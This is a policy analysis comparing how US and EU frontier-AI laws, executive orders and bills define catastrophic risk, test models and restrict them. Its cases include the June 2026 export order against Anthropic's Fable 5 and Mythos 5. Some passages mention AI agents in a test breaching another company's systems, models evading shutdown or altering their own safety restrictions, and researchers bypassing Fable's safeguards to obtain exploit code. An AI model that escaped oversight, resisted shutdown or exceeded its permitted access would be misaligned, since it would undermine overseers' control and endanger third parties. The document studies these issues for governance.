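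New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 concerned "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Before the bill was signed, the Future of Privacy Forum called its standard narrower than California's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The difference is large for rare disasters. In the earlier invented example, a model raised each attacker's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.05%, so a successful attack by any one of them was foreseeable but not probable.

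Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to the Californian law. Illinois has since passed SB 315. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups all three as closely related laws on frontier safety.

### Three bills in Congress

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced that federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk copies much of SB 53. On the same day, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is mainly about models that behave in ways nobody intended. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act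 on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, the bill would require a review of covered models before release.

| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; escape from control | Loss of control; interference with shutdown; concealment; other unintended conduct that does enough harm | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
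| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | At least 10 deaths or $100 million, but only for "other unintended conduct" | Reviewers look at capability before any harm |
| Scale | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million of computing; at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology | Covered foundation models |
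| Who could restrict the model | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |

The FRONTIER Act closes California's cyber gap by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons covered, though it does not define them. But the federal bill may create another gap, because it requires that help with a weapon be "not publicly available", while California requires that it be "expert-level". A developer could argue that help is publicly available if anyone can get it from a rival's downloadable model. The bill repeats California's exclusion, which uses sources other than foundation models as the comparison, but that exclusion is a separate clause and does not clearly settle what "not publicly available" means.

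The bill also allows officials to raise the computing threshold but not to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, some of those models would fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The FRONTIER Act's test for routine oversight is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which resembles the earlier condition for restriction. The scribe's value to hospitals would count as a benefit. An emergency order requires only an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending". But the order may cover all or part of a model's use, so the Commerce Department could exempt hospitals.

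The AI Kill Switch Act has much lower thresholds, and most of its triggers require no damage. A model that changed its own safety restrictions without permission would meet the definition of a loss-of-control scenario even if nothing else went wrong. For other unintended conduct, the bill requires deaths or economic damage, regardless of how the model caused them, so it could cover accidents in medicine or finance that the other two bills do not cover.

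Its scale test depends on the price of computing. Suppose, for illustration, that a rented chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and costs $2 an hour:

10^26 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 71 million hours

71 million × $2 ≈ $143 million

A model trained on 10^26 operations would then be large enough to fall under both the Kill Switch Act and, barely, the FRONTIER Act. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same training would cost about $71 million, and the Kill Switch Act would no longer cover the model, even though the model would be just as dangerous. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the bill's definitions every year, which could correct this.

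It is also unclear whether the Kill Switch Act would have covered the Hugging Face breach. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the breach began during a test. But the bill describes red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the agents left the test when they reached another company's systems. A bigger obstacle is that the bill covers technology that companies offer to third parties, whereas the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The poor fit may be due to timing, since the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

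The American AI Security Act comes closest to simply listing specific dangers. The NSA would examine what a model can do, and no one would have to predict how many deaths it might cause. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Congressman Gottheimer said the bill was about deploying AI safely, not stopping it.

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January. The American AI Security Act is with the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. The FRONTIER Act has been referred to Energy and Commerce and to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

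As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the president will still be a Republican. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

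### How cyber and biology came to be singled out

Much of the current US list goes back to Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" by three dangers: it could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically, or evade human control. California's three kinds of conduct are similar.

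The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3 exceeded the lower threshold, having been trained with about 10^24 operations. The threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act is nearly 100 times that amount.

Biden's order also covered harms in specific sectors, directing agencies to address discrimination in housing, hiring and public benefits, and to protect consumers and patients. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025.

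The security half of the list survived because both parties supported it. According to findings in a bill from the previous U.S. Congress, the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence community have warned that AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a bipartisan Senate bill, defined a covered model partly by the same five dangers. They appeared again in June 2026 in H.R. 9363, a House Science Committee (2026) bill on voluntary testing, and in an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026).

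Governments on both sides of the Atlantic narrowed the focus of their AI testing bodies in 2025. In February the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

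In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now CAISSI. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A year later, FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that Congress had never formally authorised the centre. Without a statute, a future secretary could widen or narrow its remit as easily as Lutnick set it.

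The size of the possible harm is a good reason for choosing biosecurity and cybersecurity, and in cybersecurity the evidence is good too. Politics probably also mattered. Almost nobody defends biological weapons, whereas the political parties disagree sharply about what counts as discrimination and what the state should do about it.

### What happened to discrimination and consumer harm

Critics of the narrower remits object that governments are neglecting existing harms to focus on disasters that may never happen. If hundreds of employers use one model to sort job applications, and it marks down people with foreign names, thousands of applicants could miss out on jobs, possibly without knowing that a model was involved. None of the US definitions would cover this harm, because it involves no weapon, no single incident and no deaths.

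Supporters of the security focus reply that existing law covers these harms. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whether the bias comes from a manager or an AI system, and the applicant can sue. Recent federal proposals reflect this reasoning. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that became the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked state laws on AI models for three years but kept state laws on how people use or deploy AI. Labour unions and consumer advocates remained concerned, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

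Existing law can address discrimination by AI models only if it is enforced. The Trump administration leaves such discrimination to existing law while weakening that law, so it is not really relying on it. Bias in a model usually appears as an unintended worse result for one group, which American lawyers call disparate impact. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority. He has also directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considers burdensome.

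Even with strong enforcement, an employer can rarely see why a model ranks applicants as it does. A public institute that tests models could find bias in a model once, so that each employer or tribunal would not have to look for it separately. There is a fairly strong case that discrimination should not be a ground for withdrawing a model, since courts and regulators can order an employer to stop using a tool. There is much less reason to stop testing for discrimination, because testing does not take a product off the market.

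### Four hard cases

The same event often meets one definition but not another. The table applies the definitions to four invented cases, which fall between an ordinary product fault and an attack on the state.

| Case | EU systemic risk | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware closes one hospital | Yes, as cyber offence | No | No | No | Yes, if the model's cyber skill is serious |
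| One flaw causes the same medical error in 300 clinics | Arguable | No | No | Probably | No |
| Banks using one model all sell at once | Arguable | No | No | Probably | No |
| A foreign state manipulates millions of voters | Yes | No | No | No | No |

In the ransomware case, a criminal gang uses a model to write software that locks a hospital's records. The hospital closes for two weeks, three patients die and the damage comes to $80 million. Under every size-of-harm test in the table, this is an ordinary crime. The tests in the EU's Code and the American AI Security Act depend instead on the model's capability, and a model that can do this to one hospital can do it to others.

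If the gang attacked 30 hospitals separately, causing $80 million in damage each time, the total would be $2.4 billion. That is well over California's threshold, but no single incident would come near it. Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that neither SB 53 nor the EU's reporting rules have a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to qualify. A self-spreading attack like WannaCry, which disrupted dozens of English hospital trusts in 2017, might count as one incident, so the law could treat the same damage very differently depending on how the attackers caused it. California's law would still exclude both kinds of attack if a person directed the model throughout.

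In the medical error, by contrast, the harm is large but there is no attacker. An update to a general-purpose model makes it drop penicillin allergies from summaries. Scribe software from a dozen vendors runs on the model, and over six months 300 patients in 300 clinics suffer serious reactions, of whom 12 die. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not apply, because omitting an allergy is not a kind of conduct they cover. The Kill Switch Act probably does, because the conduct was unintended and killed more than ten people. The error partly fits the EU definition, because it harms public health and spreads through many products, but it is hard to call a failure to copy an allergy a risk of "high-impact capabilities".

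This harm is still specific to one sector, even though the model causes it. Medical regulators can withdraw the scribes or make their vendors check for allergies. The most efficient remedy is for the developer to reverse the update, which fixes every scribe at once without taking the model away from other users, such as people who write software. A power to make developers correct such faults would be useful, but it would be a product-safety power and would not need a national-security justification.

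In the trading case, dozens of banks use the same model to advise their traders. The model misreads a false news report, the traders all sell within minutes, and shares lose $200 billion in value before partly recovering. Financial regulators would call this systemic risk, in the older sense of a failure that spreads from one institution to the rest. It also fits part of the EU definition, because the effect on the market comes from the model's reach. California's definition of property includes intangible property, so the loss might be large enough to count under its law, but selling shares is not a crime. The FRONTIER Act does not count a loss in the value of equity.

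That exclusion is sensible. Share prices fall by billions on many ordinary days, and a security agency should not be able to switch off a model because investors lost money. Financial supervisors already have better tools, including trading halts and limits on how far banks may depend on one supplier. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, $100 million of economic damage from unintended conduct would be enough for an order. Suddenly shutting down a model that dozens of banks depend on could make a financial panic worse.

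Mass manipulation fits the ordinary idea of a national-security threat better than a medical error or a market fall does, yet every US definition in the table leaves it out. For example, a foreign government could use a model to hold millions of personal conversations with voters before a close election, without causing any deaths or property loss. The EU's Code explicitly covers this case. In the US, a 2025 House bill listed persuasion alongside weapons and cyber offence among the capabilities that would be a grave threat if an adversary stole them.

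Lawmakers have good reason to be careful about adding persuasion to the grounds for restricting whole models. Persuasion is legal and usually harmless, and it is very hard to show that a campaign changed an election. The officials who decided which persuasion was too dangerous would work for a government that wants to win the next election. A law against covert foreign campaigns would address the same threat, and it would apply to the people behind the messages, whichever model wrote them.

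## How regulators decide that one domain justifies action on the whole model

Even with a legal definition of danger, a regulator still has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous enough to justify action, whether restricting it would help, and how much of it to restrict. No single law sets out the whole decision, but most of these steps already appear in a statute, an order or a developer's own rules.

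### Six steps from a threat to a restriction

Consider an invented general-purpose model that does excellent work in medicine and law. Its developer hosts it and plans to release it next month.

The regulator starts by describing a threat in enough detail to test, naming an attacker, a target and a result. "Cyber misuse" is too vague, but a regulator could test whether the model would help a criminal gang with ordinary programming skills break into hospital networks and lock their records. The choice of attacker matters because help that would make such a gang much more capable might add nothing to what a foreign intelligence service can already do.

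The regulator then sets a threshold. For example, it might judge the model too dangerous if it completes a long simulated intrusion in more than half of its attempts. The regulator should set the threshold before anyone sees the results, so that neither a developer who wants to sell the model nor an official who wants to block its release can move it afterwards.

Testers now run the model without its safeguards, since safeguards can fail and a thief who stole the weights could remove them. They make ten attempts. A model that truly succeeds exactly half the time would still succeed at least eight times in ten by luck in about 5% of tests:

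(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

If the regulator acts only on eight or more successes, it will therefore raise few false alarms. The invented model succeeds nine times, so the regulator would act. But the same rule is poor at catching models that are moderately above the threshold. A model that truly succeeds 60% of the time would reach eight successes in only about 17% of tests, so the regulator would usually miss it. The regulator can fix this by making many more attempts, which takes money and time.

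Red teams then test the safeguards by using the model as a customer would and trying to get the help the safeguards are meant to block. Suppose 20 teams each spend a week on this and two succeed. A patient gang could probably succeed too. If all 20 had failed, the case for withdrawing the model would be much weaker, although 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

The regulator also needs a comparison, so the testers run the best model the gang could already use, which completes three of ten intrusions. A gap as large as nine against three would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the new model does seem to add to what the gang can do.

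Finally, the regulator chooses the scope of its action, from a filter on certain requests to the withdrawal of the model. The table shows how much of this sequence two current sets of rules cover.

| Step | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the threat | The provider must do this | The order names cyber capability only |
| Set a threshold | The Act sets a computing threshold; providers that sign the Code of Practice set their own limits on danger | Agencies must do this, in secret |
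| Test without safeguards | The provider must evaluate the model, but the Act does not specify that safeguards must be off | Developers may take part |
| Test the safeguards | The provider must carry out adversarial testing | Not mentioned |
| Compare with what is available | Not expressly required | Not mentioned |
| Choose the scope | The European Commission may request measures that are "necessary and appropriate" | The order gives no power to restrict a model |

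Voluntary practice covers some of the gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their strongest models with safeguards reduced or off, and the UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards as well as capabilities. Comparing a model with others shows whether restricting it would take anything away from attackers, but such comparisons are still mostly recommended rather than done.

### One domain is enough

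Under most thresholds, a model that crosses the line in one domain needs extra safeguards or restrictions, regardless of its results in the others. The EU's enforcement provisions refer to "a systemic risk", in the singular, so the Commission needs to find only one. OpenAI rates each category of danger separately. Executive Order 14409 covers only one domain, so it needs no rule for combining several.

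Here are the results for the invented model, with a biology test added.

| Domain | Result | Threshold for the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Answers 97% of clinical questions correctly | None | Left to medical regulators |
| Law | Answers 94% of legal questions correctly | None | Left to legal regulators and courts |
| Biology | Makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed | 2 times | Below |
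| Cyber | Completes 9 of 10 simulated intrusions | 8 of 10 | Above |

The cyber result alone puts the model over the line. To see why regulators do not average the domains, suppose that they gave it marks out of 100, for quality in medicine and law and for safety in biology and cyber, and set a pass mark of 70:

(97 + 94 + 80 + 20) ÷ 4 ≈ 73

The model would pass. If its developer then taught it to translate poetry and it scored 98 for that, its average would rise to about 78. The hospital networks would be in just as much danger, because an attacker would choose to use the model's dangerous abilities rather than its safe ones.

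The model's medical and legal work still matters when the regulator chooses how broadly to act, because lawful users would lose access to it. A high score in medicine does not refute the finding that the model is dangerous, but it may be a very good argument for a narrower remedy. The FRONTIER Act's test for routine oversight does not fully separate these two questions, since enough medical benefit could offset a cyber danger.

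The rule also has a blind spot. Suppose that each threshold stands for a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. A model with a 1.1% chance in cyber and none elsewhere would cross a threshold. A model with a 0.9% chance in each of four independent domains would cross none, yet its total risk would be more than three times as high:

1 − 0.991^4 ≈ 3.6%

In practice, nobody can measure such chances this precisely, and thresholds in different domains rarely represent the same amount of expected harm. A regulator could reduce the problem by more closely examining any model that comes close to several thresholds.

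### The price of a longer list

If one alarm is enough to trigger action, every domain on the list is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose that a model is safe in every domain and that each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it dangerous. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k domains is 1 − 0.95^k:

| Domains tested | Chance of at least one false alarm |
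|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% |
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 8 | 33.7% |

Real tests of one model are unlikely to be fully independent. If the same mistake, such as leaked test answers, caused all the false alarms, the figure for four domains could be as low as 5%. However the tests are related, it could not be higher than 20%.

A regulator that withdrew every flagged model might withdraw mostly safe ones. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, each in one domain, and that the test for that domain catches 90% of them. Four tests would then flag four or five of the dangerous models. If they also flagged about 18 of the 95 safe models, roughly four in five flagged models would be safe.

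A regulator that restricts a whole model after an alarm in any one domain could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across four domains, each test would need a rate of about 1.3%, but the tests would then miss more dangerous models. Alternatively, the regulator could run a second, independent test after each alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, both would wrongly flag a safe model only 0.25% of the time in each domain, or about 1% of the time across four. But if each test misses 10% of dangerous models, requiring both to agree would miss 19%.

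As with the precautionary rule in biology, whether to risk acting on a false alarm or missing a real threat should depend on how disruptive the response would be. One alarm can justify a filter or a few weeks' delay, but withdrawing a model should require at least a second test, unless an attack seems close.

This arithmetic gives some support to the short lists in US law. Testing for biological risk is probably still worth a few more false alarms because the possible harm is so large. A test for every social harm would be harder to justify, at least if each test could take a model off the market.

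### Marginal risk, and a common level that keeps rising

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, made an early official use of marginal risk as a test in a report on open-weight models. The agency assessed what risk publishing a model's weights adds beyond that from closed models and existing technology such as web search. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risk grew.

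The models it considered are long out of date, but the method has spread. Developers now compare new models with rival models, and opponents of the June 2026 order relied heavily on such comparisons. California's SB 53 includes a version of the method in its exclusion for publicly available information.

The obvious objection is that each developer can point to the others. Suppose that regulators act only when a new model makes an attacker at least 50% more likely to succeed than the best model already available. Several developers take turns to release models that each raise the chance by 20%:

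1.2^4 ≈ 2.1

1.2^10 ≈ 6.2

Attackers are twice as likely to succeed after four releases and six times as likely after ten, but no single release has come near the limit. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim that its own model added little to the risk.

One solution is to compare every model with a fixed baseline. In biology, the High threshold in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. California's exclusion has a similar effect because it doesn't count a rival's model as a source. Under a fixed baseline, the fourth developer in the example would be held responsible for the doubling.

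A fixed baseline, however, creates the opposite problem. If equally capable models are already free to download, withdrawing the newest one greatly harms its users but barely hinders an attacker. To account for this, the same OpenAI framework lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them, but only if the company announces the change, judges that it would not meaningfully increase the risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

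It seems best for regulators to use the fixed baseline to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, because that answer should not change whenever a competitor releases something. They should then consider current alternatives when choosing a response, because those determine whether a restriction would work. If restricting one model alone would achieve nothing, regulators may have to act on rival models too.

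### A cyber threshold that only cleared officials can see

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to build a US procedure in consultation with several White House offices and the Commerce Department.

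These bodies must maintain a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

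The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order sets no waiting period between release to the partners and release to the public. It also leaves unclear how the 30 days would work if a developer skipped the partners and released its model directly to the public.

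Cyber capability is the only trigger. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but had only ordinary hacking skills would not be a covered frontier model. This limit reduces false alarms and relies on the domain with better tests, but it leaves biological risk, the larger possible disaster, to other procedures.

The order cannot serve as the legal basis for a licensing system. Its section on frontier models rules out any reading that would "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier likened their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the restriction applies only to the frontier model section, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers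 untouched. Later the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The agencies had finished the framework by 3 August, when a White House official confirmed it was complete but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. The White House had still not published it when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October, and no public version seems to have followed by early December. Conner's questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

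Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a cyber benchmark secret. Attackers can learn from a published test which abilities the government fears most, and the test's answers can leak into training data. Secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend, because developers cannot plan for a limit they do not know, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally to every company. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's published criteria.

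The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work for the Pentagon, assess the standards independently. Another proposal is for the government's standards institute to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Both would keep the benchmark secret, so they seem to be improvements with little downside. The partner criteria matter particularly to hospitals because the order also directs officials to help rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

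### Is the US framework really voluntary?

Participation is voluntary on paper, and the order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Critics think developers have little real choice. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. TechTarget points out that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The Commerce Department's action in June gave every developer another reason to cooperate, because it showed that the government could take a model offline by other means.

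A calculation with invented figures shows how much pressure this could create. If joining the framework delays sales worth $100 million, and a forced suspension would cost $2 billion, a developer does better to join whenever it believes that refusing would raise the chance of a suspension by more than 5 percentage points:

$100 million ÷ $2 billion = 5%

A company's lawyers can reach that conclusion without any official making a threat. But participation alone does not prove coercion, because a developer might join to get the NSA's help in finding dangers or to reassure customers with government approval. The best evidence would be what happened to a developer that openly refused and released a covered model anyway, but no such case appears to be public.

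If the framework is mandatory in effect, it imposes most of the burdens of a licence on developers without the usual protections. An applicant for a formal licence can normally read the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. The order explicitly creates no rights a developer could enforce in court. A statute that openly required testing could demand more of developers and still treat them more fairly.

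### CAISSI in November 2026

The government's civilian testing centre, CAISI, might have provided some public evidence, but it is in poor condition. The order does not name it and lists its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only among those the agencies consult. The centre's weakness matters most for biological weapons, which are within its remit but not covered by the order.

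On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described a division that was "tiny", though it gave no staff count, and that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer published reports on particular models.

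The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lost two directors in a few months. Collin Burns left within days of his appointment in April, after the White House learned that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since.

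CAISI's funding has not kept up with its work. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the centre struggles to recruit experts who could earn much more at a private company.

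Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the fear would be easier to dismiss if the centre were still publishing. Without its publications, outsiders have to rely on developers' own tests, foreign institutes and whatever the NSA chooses to release.

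### Alerts, evaluations and recalls in the EU

The EU's procedure is public and can end in the removal of a model. It can begin with a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports has held its first meeting. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, and it must give its reasons. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) adds that a majority of all members must agree, which means at least 31 of the 60. An alert does not oblige the Commission to investigate, and the Commission can also investigate without one.

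*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for documents and other information. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, whether or not it suspects a breach. In either case, it must first consult a board of member states.

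*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the European Commission request a model's weights and every level of access that the provider's employees have when it evaluates a model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal how officials tested the model. These powers would let officials properly test the model without its safeguards. But the EU may not have enough people to carry out many such tests. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

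The strongest powers are in Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", yet oddly, the stronger power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition. The Commission would still have to show that restriction or withdrawal was proportionate, and in practice it would surely want an evaluation first. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead.

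These measures are formally requests under the Act, but the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring one. It must first send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. To do so, the Commission needs at least an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. This power therefore might not cover a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule, and the Commission would have to use the slower procedure.

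The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information by the end of the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety and security, including outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Article 91 obliges a model's provider to supply the requested information, although Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which might suggest that replies were optional.

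*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation of any model under the Act, or to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled one.

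## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government used powers that Congress had written for exports to withdraw two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capability. The order also affected law firms and software companies that had not been accused of wrongdoing. The European Commission has powers designed for withdrawing models but has never withdrawn one.

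### Three days on sale, nineteen days offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of cyber defenders in Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to the government.

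At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model without a government licence, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night and sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026).

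On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, allowed a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. The public still could not use Fable 5, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Fable came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model more restricted than before, even on basic biology questions.

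Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research. It is unclear how much of this was a formal condition. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the added safeguards as part of an agreement with the government, but no text appears to be public. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because President Trump had signed an order four weeks earlier that disclaimed any mandatory preclearance of new models.

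### How a limit on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover intangible technology as well as objects, so emailing a controlled design abroad can be an export.

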